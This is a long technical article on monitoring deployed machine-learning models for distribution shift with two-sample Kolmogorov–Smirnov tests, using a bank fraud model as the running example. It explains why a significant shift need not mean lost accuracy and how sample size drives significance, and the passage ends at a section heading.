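# Detecting distribution shift with two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, and why a significant shift need not reduce accuracy

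## Monitoring a deployed model before the right answers arrive

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives after deployment. Shift can make the model less accurate, so teams monitor for it, often with a statistical test that compares recent inputs with older ones. A common choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The team gets an alarm when that gap is larger than chance would usually produce. An alarm alone does not establish that the model has become less accurate, because a test on the inputs uses neither the model's predictions nor the right answers.

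### A fraud model without its labels

A bank might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to mark each card payment as fraudulent or genuine. The inputs, or features, are facts available at the time of payment, such as the amount, the country, the hour and the kind of shop. The right answer, or label, comes later. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), a payment is usually labelled as fraud after a chargeback request, in which the cardholder asks for the money back, generally nearly a month after the payment. Some labels are wrong, because cardholders miss some frauds and some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud. Delays can be shorter. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in one real detection system, the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards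 within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

In other fields, labels take longer to arrive, or the delay is built into the prediction. One case in Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, is a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. Its labels cannot be complete until the 14 days are over. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period, and says it lasts days to months in fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment.

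*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which an alarm went off when precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. A one-week label delay postponed it by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period.

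Inputs, by contrast, are available immediately and require no extra collection. The only reason to monitor them is that they stand in for accuracy, which the bank cannot yet measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that teams rely on such proxies where labels come late or never. It found much less evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. In the simulation just mentioned, none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal, even though precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

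### Accuracy and risk

The bank compares two sets of data. The reference sample is the older one and usually comes from training or validation, such as the month of payments on which the bank last checked the model against known labels. The current window is the batch being tested, such as yesterday's payments.

Accuracy is the proportion of predictions that are right. For fraud it can be a poor guide. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that passes every payment is 99.9% accurate and catches nothing. A more general measure starts from a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each combination of prediction and truth. The bank might count a blocked genuine payment as 1 and a missed fraud as 100. Risk is the expected loss, the average cost over the whole distribution of payments. In the notation of Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model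 and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, with f for the model, X for the inputs and Y for the label,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, risk is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. The bank cannot observe risk directly, so it estimates risk by averaging the loss over labelled payments. It has almost no labels for yesterday's payments.

### Three ways for data to shift

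Inputs and labels together follow a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of payment and verdict. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

P(X) describes which payments occur. P(Y|X) is the probability that a payment of a given description is fraudulent. P(Y) is the overall fraud rate, and P(X|Y) describes what fraudulent and genuine payments each look like.

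**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses social and economic facts to make predictions about its customers, while its customer base slowly changes. At the bank, customers make more and larger purchases in December, but a purchase of any given description is as likely to be genuine as it was in June. Covariate shift can still reduce accuracy. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the labeling rule is the same, but a model trained only on photographs may not apply it correctly to cartoons.

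**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs change. For example, names for soft drinks differ across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. For the bank, concept shift occurs when thieves learn to imitate ordinary grocery shopping, so that a payment that used to be safe is now a fraud risk.

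**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during flu season, but flu causes the same symptoms.

These definitions overlap, so a label shift can also be a concept shift. Suppose that large foreign payments make up half of all frauds and 5% of genuine payments, and that fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of all payments. This is pure label shift. Large foreign payments rise from 5.45% to 5.9% of the total, which is easy to miss, but the probability that such a payment is fraudulent rises from about 9% to about 17%. Because P(Y|X) has changed, this is also a concept shift. P(Y|X) can stay the same under label shift if the inputs completely determine the label. Real changes are often more complicated. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic can alter how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs alter its symptoms,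 which breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

Concept shift can also leave the inputs unchanged. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped but the pictures stayed the same, no test on the pictures could detect the change. Solozobov tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial shifts. It detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but missed the concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged.

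Papers disagree on what to call these changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines "concept drift" as any change in P(X,Y). *Frouros* (2022) defines it as a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs also change, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) as a change in P(Y|X) with the inputs held fixed. "Data drift" usually means a change in P(X). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "virtual drift" for the same thing, but *CaDrift* (2026) uses it only for changes in P(X) that leave P(Y|X) unchanged. *CaDrift* also calls a change in P(Y|X) "distributional shift", a term used elsewhere for any change in distribution. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) collect the variants in a table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards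 and Technology still describe common terminology as nascent in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Here covariate, concept and label shift have the meanings given above, and "shift" alone means any change in P(X,Y). A test on inputs can detect only a change in P(X), which may be part of any of the three.

### What a hypothesis test does

Two batches of payments always differ somewhat, even when nothing has changed. A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding whether a difference is larger than this ordinary variation would explain. It starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the reference sample and the current window come from the same distribution. It then reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which is larger the more the two samples differ.

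Suppose the bank has 1,000 payments in each sample, and foreign payments make up 10% of the reference sample and 13% of the current window. Under the null hypothesis that the distribution has not changed, a gap of at least three percentage points in either direction would appear in about 35 of every 1,000 such comparisons. This probability, about 0.035, is the p-value.

The significance level, written α, is the cut-off that the bank chooses beforehand. At α = 0.05, the bank calls this gap statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis, but at α = 0.01 it does not. The level also limits false alarms. With α = 0.05, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

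A test's power is the probability that it will detect a particular change if that change is real. If the true share of foreign payments has risen from 10% to 13%, two samples of 1,000 give a power of only about 56% at α = 0.05, so the bank would miss the change nearly half the time. Larger samples raise the power to detect trivial changes as well as serious ones.

The p-value of 0.035 is calculated on the assumption that nothing has changed, so it is not the probability that nothing has changed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the calculation. This calculation treats payments as independent, but a bank's payments are not, because the same customers pay repeatedly and a sale at one large shop leads to thousands of similar payments. A small p-value may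 reflect that dependence instead of a shift.

A statistically significant shift may also be too small to matter. Greenland and colleagues warn that very minor effects can be significant in a large study. Even people trained in statistics can mistake significance for importance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to researchers and statisticians, and found that people commonly confuse statistical significance with practical relevance.

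### Has it changed, by how much, and is the model worse?

The bank has three questions about yesterday's payments, and each needs its own kind of answer.

*Has the distribution changed?* The p-value bears on this one.

Determining how much has changed requires an estimate of size, such as the three-point gap or a distance between the two distributions. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) separate this question from whether there is any shift. For each kind of shift, they estimate a magnitude and then compute a p-value.

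*Is the model worse?* This is a question about risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the risk on new data with the risk on old data plus a tolerance ε that the user sets in advance, and treat a shift as harmful only if

R_new(f) > R_old(f) + ε.

If we measure harm by accuracy and tolerate a drop of up to two percentage points, a fall from 95% to 94% is harmless and a fall from 95% to 90% is harmful. A shift that makes the model more accurate also counts as harmless. A statistical test can't determine the tolerance, because choosing it requires a judgement about how serious the model's errors are.

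The p-value of 0.035 and the three-point gap are calculated from the payments alone, so they would be the same whether the bank's model was excellent or useless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a feature that consists of random noise. If that feature shifts, the data have changed, but there is no reason to expect the model to do worse.

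An alarm can therefore seem unnecessary for two different reasons. It may be a false alarm, which here means an alarm raised when the distribution has not changed, or it may be a correct detection of a real but harmless shift.

| What has happened | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the distribution | False alarm | Correct silence |
| A change, with performance inside the tolerance | Alarm about a harmless shift | Nothing lost |
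| A change, with performance outside the tolerance | Useful alarm | Missed harmful shift |

Many authors do not distinguish false alarms from alarms about harmless shifts. Bayram and colleagues write of "false alarms" when a change in the data leaves performance intact, and Nguyen and colleagues call the same event a false positive. Maia Polo and colleagues instead use "false alarm" for the rejection of a true null hypothesis of no shift. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A bank that tests one feature every day at α = 0.05 should expect up to about 18 false alarms a year if nothing ever changes, and it can reduce that number by choosing a stricter level. A stricter level does not address the cause of alarms about harmless shifts, because the test has correctly detected a change in the data, while the bank wants to know whether the model has become less accurate.

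To deduce from a significant shift in the inputs that a model is less accurate, we need a premise linking the inputs to the model's errors, and the test does not provide one. The inference might still be right often enough to be useful, if significant shifts and losses of accuracy tend to occur together. Evidence on whether they do comes from the mathematics of the test and of prediction error, experiments in which researchers create shifts on purpose, records from hospitals and other live data streams, and studies of how well drift scores predict the loss of accuracy.

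## How the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works and is applied to model inputs

One proportion from each sample was enough to compare foreign payments, but most numeric features can't be summarized by a single number. Payment amounts can rise on average, spread out, or bunch around a new price while the average stays the same. The two-sample KS test therefore compares a feature's whole distribution in the reference sample with that in the current window. Hodges, in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, credits the test to Nikolai Smirnov, who proposed it in 1939 by analogy with Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 test, which compares one sample with a distribution that the user specifies in full. Smirnov's version needs only the two samples.

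### The largest gap between two curves

The empirical cumulative distribution function of a sample gives, for every value x, the share of observations that are no larger than x. Its graph is a staircase that starts at 0, rises by 1/n at each of the n observations, and reaches 1 at the largest. Write F_n for the staircase of the n reference payments and G_m for that of the m payments in the current window. The KS distance is

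D = sup_x |F_n(x) − G_m(x)|,

where sup, the supremum, is in this case simply the maximum. Both staircases change only at observed values, so a computer has to check only those n + m points.

Suppose the reference sample consists of payments of 12, 18, 25, 31 and 60 euros, and the current window of 40, 45, 70, 85 and 120. Sorting all ten together gives:

| Payment (€) | Sample | F (reference) | G (current) | Gap |
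|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 18 | Reference | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 25 | Reference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 31 | Reference | 0.8 | 0 | **0.8** |
| 40 | Current | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 45 | Current | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | Reference | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 70 | Current | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 85 | Current | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 120 | Current | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Four-fifths of the reference payments are 31 euros or less and none of the current ones are, which gives a KS distance of 0.8 at 31 euros.

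### From the gap to a p-value

Under the null hypothesis, both samples come from the same distribution, so all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten amounts to the first sample are equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments that produce a gap of at least 0.8.

The orderings that make up that share can be counted by hand. A gap of at least 0.8 with the reference sample ahead occurs if, at some point in the sorted list, at least four more reference payments than current ones have appeared. Six orderings begin with four reference payments. In four others, one current payment is among the first four places and reference payments fill the rest of the first six. Swapping the two samples gives ten more orderings, so the p-value is 20/252, or about 0.079. At α = 0.05 the bank does not reject the null hypothesis, although the two samples barely overlap. With five payments in each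 sample, only complete separation would be significant (2/252, or about 0.008).

The count used only the order of the payments, not their sizes, so the null distribution of D is the same for every continuous distribution, meaning one in which exact ties have probability zero. D would not change if the bank converted euros to dollars or took logarithms. MIT's *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves this by relating every continuous distribution to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If we replace each payment with the share of the underlying distribution that lies below it, the results are uniform and stay in the same order. The same critical values therefore work for amounts, ages and temperatures.

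For larger samples, Hodges draws each ordering as a path on a grid, with a step right for an observation from one sample and a step up for an observation from the other. D is large when the path goes far from the diagonal. A computer can count the paths that stay within a corridor around the diagonal by adding, at each grid point in the corridor, the counts for the point to its left and the point below it. The exact p-value is the share of all paths that leave the corridor.

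Smirnov also found what happens as both samples grow, and Feller (1948), in *On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Limit Theorems for Empirical Distributions*, gave a simpler derivation that covers both the one-sample and the two-sample case. First rescale the distance:

λ = D · √(nm/(n+m)).

Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a value at least as large as λ approaches

p = 2 Σ (−1)^(k−1) exp(−2k²λ²), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

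This limit is the Kolmogorov distribution. In the example λ is about 1.26 and the series gives 0.082, close to the exact 0.079. The terms shrink so fast that for small p-values the first is enough, p ≈ 2 exp(−2λ²). Setting that equal to α and solving for λ gives the critical value c(α) = √(ln(2/α)/2), which is 1.358 for α = 0.05 and 1.628 for α = 0.01. The bank rejects the null hypothesis when

D > c(α) · √((n+m)/(nm)).

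With 1,000 payments in each sample, the gap must exceed 0.061 to be significant at α = 0.05. This threshold falls as the samples grow, so with enough data any fixed difference in distribution, however small, becomes significant.

The limiting distribution can give inaccurate p-values for small samples. For two samples of 12, Hodges found relative errors of 9% and 23% in the p-values between 0.002 and 0.05. When he added one observation to one of the samples, the errors rose to between 38% and 180%. Exact p-values can take only certain values, because D can take only certain values. MIT reports that with 20 observations in each sample, no p-value between 0.0335 and 0.0811 is possible, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only 3.35% of the time.

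Software can now do the exact count for samples that were far too large for it in the 1950s. *ks_2samp*, a function in the standard Python library SciPy, attempts it by default when both samples have fewer than 10,000 observations, and otherwise uses the limiting distribution. In *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…*, Viehmann (2021) rewrote the recursion to track the proportion of paths that leave the corridor, which avoids the rounding errors of subtracting a number very close to 1 from 1. SciPy's function also returns the value at which the largest gap occurs and which curve is higher there, and these are often more useful than the p-value to an engineer investigating an alarm. For the ten payments above, the largest gap is at 31 euros and the reference curve is higher, which means that current payments tend to be larger.

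### One test per feature

The KS test handles one numeric variable at a time, and a fraud model may have dozens, so analysts usually fix a reference sample, collect a current window, and test each feature separately. If the bank tests 50 features a day at α = 0.05 and nothing has changed, it should expect two or three significant results a day. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%.

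The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing α by the number of features, K. The bank raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, here 0.001. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most K × α/K = α, however the features depend on one another. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential comparison of shift detectors, uses the correction for that reason. The correction also lowers the test's power. With 1,000 payments in each sample, a feature now needs a gap of 0.087 to cause an alarm, up from 0.061.

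A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged features that have not changed. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/K, and flags that feature and all those ranked before it. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni compares each with 0.01 and flags only the first feature. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in turn and flags the first three. Its guarantee requires some assumption about how the tests depend on one another. If no feature has changed, every flag is wrong, so both methods limit the chance of any alarm to α. They differ in how many features they flag once something has changed.

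Libraries implement these steps. Alibi Detect, an open-source library from Seldon, has a detector that takes the reference data and a significance level and tests each new batch. According to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the user can choose either correction and get the KS distances along with the p-values. The detector can return one result for the whole batch or a separate one for each feature. It doesn't correct the separate results, so a team that reads 50 of them again gets two or three false alarms a day. DataEval, another library, offers the same two corrections.

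Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests over time. Even with Bonferroni, checking 50 features daily can raise as many false alarms in a year as testing one feature daily.

### Images, text and the model's own outputs

Testing each feature separately makes little sense for a photograph. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no single number means much. The Bonferroni correction would also require a p-value below 0.000016. Teams therefore first convert each input into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and run the KS tests on the representation.

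Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways to reduce images to fewer numbers. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of pixels that vary most across the training images, and they kept 32 of these. A random projection mixes the pixels with random weights. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, and the compressed version is used as the representation. For text, the usual choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning. Seldon cautions that a test on embeddings is not strictly a test of the inputs, because the result depends on how the embedding model was trained.

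The representation can also come from the monitored model. A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class, and black-box shift detection compares these outputs between the reference sample and the current window, without access to the model's internals. The team runs one KS test per class on the probabilities and applies a Bonferroni correction. If only the predicted classes are available, the team uses a chi-squared test, which compares the number of predictions in each class with the number expected if the two samples had the same class proportions.

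The method began as a way to detect label shift, where it has a mathematical justification. Suppose the bank's model flags 80% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. Under label shift these rates stay fixed, because the distribution of inputs within each class doesn't change. If fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of payments, the share of flagged payments rises from 1.79% to 2.58%. In general, the proportions of predicted classes equal a fixed matrix, built from the model's hit and error rates, multiplied by the proportions of true classes. If that matrix is invertible, the predicted proportions change whenever the true ones do. A model that flagged 1% of both frauds and genuine payments would have a matrix with no inverse, and it would still flag 1% of payments if fraud doubled.

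This justification does not hold for other kinds of shift, although Rabanser and colleagues found that the method often works there too. They also warn that any reduction can hide a shift, because many inputs share the same representation and the inputs can change while the distribution of representations stays the same. A classifier's outputs discard everything that is irrelevant to its choice of class. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, therefore use activations from inside the network. For each class, they measure how far an input's activations in one layer are from the average for training examples of that class, then run KS tests on these distances. On several image datasets with covariate shifts, this detected more shifts than testing the output probabilities did.

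The outputs discard some information about the inputs, but that information may not matter for accuracy. For example, a change in the background of a photograph doesn't make the model worse if every prediction stays the same. However, without labels, a shift in the outputs doesn't show whether accuracy has changed either. More payments may get a high fraud score because fraud has increased and the model is correctly catching it, or because the model has started to misclassify holiday shopping as fraud.

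The choice of reference sample also affects the result. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) ran KS tests on the predicted probabilities of a medical imaging model. They used data from four sources to represent four hospitals and added artificial drift to some batches. When they compared every hospital with one pooled reference sample, about 65% of the batches without added drift triggered no alarm. This rose to 86% when each hospital had its own reference sample. Some of the extra alarms with the pooled sample probably reflected real but permanent differences between a hospital's ordinary patients and the pool. However, the individual reference samples were small, with as few as 11 patients.

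### Uses with language models

A language model's inputs and outputs are text, so monitoring tools must convert each prompt or response into a number or a category before applying the same tests. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that industrial tools for monitoring language models have converged on KS tests for continuous measures and the population stability index, described below, for discrete ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose among listed options, runs a KS test on a moving window and a chi-squared test on the decisions in each block of 50. To account for repeated testing, it sets the alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without any shift ever raise an alarm.

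Several uses keep the prompts fixed and check whether a provider has silently changed the model. *You've Changed* (2025) computes linguistic features of generated texts and compares two sets of texts with KS tests, one feature at a time. It wrongly describes the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does not use the KS test. It repeatedly sends one prompt, requests a single token (a word or piece of a word), and records the log-probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so a statistical test is still necessary, and the paper uses the average difference between the two sets of log-probabilities as its statistic.

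The KS test is unsuitable for monitoring categories, because they have no order. In a simulation from *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), a language model sorts prompts into five categories. The simulation compares the category proportions in each week's 3,000 prompts with those in 20,000 earlier prompts, using a divergence, which measures how far two sets of proportions differ. It also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 50 features.

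### Changes in the tails

Both cumulative curves start at 0 and end at 1, so there is little room for a gap near either end. Suppose the largest 1% of payments become ten times as large and all others stay the same. The curves differ only above the 99th percentile, so the true gap cannot exceed 0.01. With 1,000 payments in each sample, a gap must reach 0.061 to be significant, so the bank would almost certainly miss the change, even though fraud may cost the most on the largest payments.

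One remedy is to give gaps near the ends more weight. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values…* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) describes a version of the test that divides each gap by √(t(1−t)), where t is the share of the pooled data at or below that point. A gap at the 99th percentile then counts about five times as much as an equal gap at the median. The paper also recommends the Kuiper test, which adds the largest gap above the reference curve to the largest gap below it. This helps when a distribution spreads out at both ends, because the current curve then lies above the reference curve on the left and below it on the right. It would not help with the bank's large payments, where the curves separate in only one direction.

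Even in the middle of the distribution, the KS test has only modest power to detect any particular change. Hodges remarks that it is not very powerful when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, and considers this a natural trade-off for a test that can detect any difference given enough data.

### Ties and permutation p-values

The equal-likelihood argument assumed that no two values are the same, but many features have repeated values, such as the hour of a payment, the number of items in a basket, or a yes-or-no flag. With ties, the standard p-values are too large, sometimes by a wide margin. In the foreign-payment example, if we code foreign payments as 1 and domestic ones as 0, shares of 10% and 13% give D = 0.03. With 1,000 payments in each sample, λ is 0.67 and the KS series gives a p-value of 0.76, whereas the direct comparison of the two proportions gave 0.035. SciPy's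 function assumes continuous data, so a team that runs it on every column of a table will often miss changes in its yes-or-no features.

A permutation test avoids the problem by working out the null distribution from the data. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Compute D for the two real samples.
2. Pool all the observations, then draw n of them at random, without replacement, as a new first sample. The rest form the second.
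3. Compute D for this artificial pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the rank of the real D among all the values, counted from the largest and divided by their number.

For the foreign payments, this gives a p-value of about 0.04, consistent with the direct comparison. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that the permutation test has the same critical values as the ordinary one in large samples, whether the data are continuous, discrete or mixed. Their software counts the permutations exactly instead of sampling them. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) gives a guarantee on the permutation test's power that does not rely on the limiting distribution.

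A Bonferroni-corrected test cannot detect any shift if it uses too few random permutations. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A bank that tests 100 features at an overall significance level of 0.05 needs a p-value below 0.0005, so its monitor could never raise an alarm.

Permutation also doesn't correct for dependence between observations. Shuffling treats every ordering as equally likely, which is false when neighbouring observations resemble each other. Rafael-Palou and colleagues nevertheless chose permutation partly because successive outputs may be correlated. In *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015), a study of radiation measurements, permutation removed the bias from ties but produced more false positives than the standard test in a simulation. The inflated p-values from ties may have been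 offsetting an opposite bias.

### Features that change together

Per-feature tests cannot detect a change in how features relate to one another. Suppose large payments occur by day and small ones at night in the reference sample, and the reverse is true in the current window. If the overall distributions of amounts and hours are the same in both, the two KS distances are zero apart from sampling noise, and more data will not help. A fraud model that relies on the combination of amount and hour could still start to fail. A KS test on the model's outputs might detect the change, because the outputs depend on both features together.

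Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to two similar observations and a value near zero to two very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between observations. The squared MMD is then

average k within the reference sample + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the two.

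If the distributions are the same, payments resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the MMD is close to zero. In the example of amounts and hours, a large daytime payment has many close neighbours in the reference sample and few in the current window, so the MMD is positive. A permutation test gives the p-value. The method compares every pair of observations, which is slow for large samples, and its power falls as the number of features grows. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction performed about as well as MMD.

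### Anderson–Darling and the population stability index

The Anderson–Darling test also compares cumulative curves one feature at a time, but it sums squared gaps across all the observations, whereas the KS test uses only the largest gap. Many moderate gaps can therefore add up to a significant result even when none is large enough to be significant in the KS test. The formula in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) divides each squared gap by t(1−t), apart from a small correction for ties. This divisor is smallest in the tails, so differences there count for more.

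The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and compares the proportions. If p_i is the share of the reference sample in bin i and q_i the share of the current window,

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i).

The PSI works for categories as well as numbers, although the result for a numeric feature depends on where the user draws the bins. Unlike a p-value, it measures the size of a change. For the foreign payments, with two bins, shares of 10% and 13% give a PSI of about 0.009 whether they come from a thousand payments or a million. The user has to decide how large a value should cause an alarm.

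## How sample size decides which shifts are significant

The p-value of a KS test, unlike the population stability index, depends on both the number of payments and how much their distribution has changed. If the two true distributions differ at all, the p-value falls towards zero as the samples grow, and an alarm becomes almost certain.

The two-sample KS test is consistent against every alternative, according to *Comparison of two distributions*, a set of lecture notes. This means that for any fixed difference between the distributions, the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis tends to 1 as the samples grow. To see why, suppose the true curves are furthest apart at some amount x, where the gap is Δ. In samples of sizes n and m, the gap at x averages Δ, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 · √((n+m)/(nm)). The significance threshold at α = 0.05 is 1.358 · √((n+m)/(nm)). As both samples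 grow, the standard deviation and the threshold shrink towards zero while Δ stays the same, so the observed gap eventually exceeds the threshold nearly every time.

### One small shift at five sample sizes

Suppose the logarithm of the payment amount has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by 0.05. Every payment is then about 5% larger, as it might be after a year of inflation. The cumulative distribution functions of two normal distributions with the same spread differ most halfway between their means, where the gap is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Here δ is the shift in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For δ = 0.05, the true KS distance is about 0.02.

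| Payments in each sample | Smallest significant D (α = 0.05) | Shift in the mean with that true D | p-value if the observed D is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.49 SD | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 SD | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.048 SD | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.015 SD | 10^−17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.005 SD | 10^−173 |

Payments are 5% larger in every case, but the same gap of 0.02 is not significant with 1,000 payments in each sample, barely significant with 10,000, and highly significant with 100,000.

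The p-value is 0.99 even though the distributions differ, because a gap of 0.02 is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution differ by about 0.039 on average. Small samples also exaggerate the size of a shift for this reason. If the true distance is 0.02, samples of 1,000 will usually show a larger one.

The argument for consistency also shows that about 24,000 payments in each sample are enough to give the bank at least a 95% chance of detecting the 5% rise. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many payments.

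### The smaller sample sets the limit

Teams often have far more reference data than current data. The threshold depends on the two sample sizes, n and m, through the effective sample size, nm/(n+m). This is n/2 when the samples are the same size, and it is always less than the size of the smaller sample.

Suppose the current window has 1,000 payments. With 1,000 reference payments, the effective sample size is 500 and the threshold is 0.061. Increasing the reference sample to 10,000 raises the effective size to 909 and lowers the threshold to 0.045. With a million reference payments, the effective size is 999 and the threshold is 0.043, and more reference data will hardly change either. For an observed gap of 0.02 to be significant, the current window needs at least 4,600 payments, even with an unlimited reference sample. A bank with 1,000 payments a day would need five days to collect that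 many.

### The problem in statistics

Joseph Berkson described the large-sample problem in 1938 for the chi-squared test. In a passage quoted in *everything is significant* (2017), he argued that no real series of observations follows a normal curve exactly, so a large enough sample will produce a small p-value however slight the discrepancy. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) cites him among many authors who found it implausible that an effect is exactly zero. The bank's null hypothesis, that two days' payments come from exactly the same distribution, is hardly more plausible, because prices, customers and shops change a little all the time.

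The problem became more common as datasets grew. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli, in *Too Big to Fail* (2013), surveyed research on information systems, where samples often contain well over 10,000 observations. They found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient, without considering whether the effect was large enough to matter. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* explains that the problem arises in medical databases because common test statistics grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, even when the effect stays the same. The same reason applies to the KS test.

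In the 1930s, Harold Jeffreys drew the stronger conclusion that no fixed cut-off could sensibly measure evidence at every sample size. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022) reproduces a table in which he calculated how many standard errors an estimate must be from zero before the data support a real effect. This threshold rises from about 2 with 100 observations to about 3 with 10,000, whereas the usual 5% cut-off is always 1.96. Dennis Lindley later showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a 95% probability of being true. This can happen when the sample is so large that even a significant estimate is closer to zero than a real effect would probably have put it.

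Jeffreys's rule would prevent some borderline alarms, but not those about small, real shifts in very large samples. His cut-off grows with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, while the evidence for a fixed shift grows much faster, with the square root of the sample size itself. The 5% rise in payments is real, and its p-value of 10^−17 is significant under either cut-off.

*To P or not to P* (2013) defends p-values on the grounds that a large sample reliably gives a small p-value only if the null hypothesis is false, in which case it is right to doubt it. The paper cites Hurlbert and Lombardi, who call the usual complaint about large samples the "fallacy of the obese n". It concedes that a p-value can mislead readers who don't also know the effect size and sample size, but says that researchers should rarely report a p-value alone. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever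 p < 0.05 relies on the p-value alone, so this defence does not cover it.

### A published p-value of 10^−280

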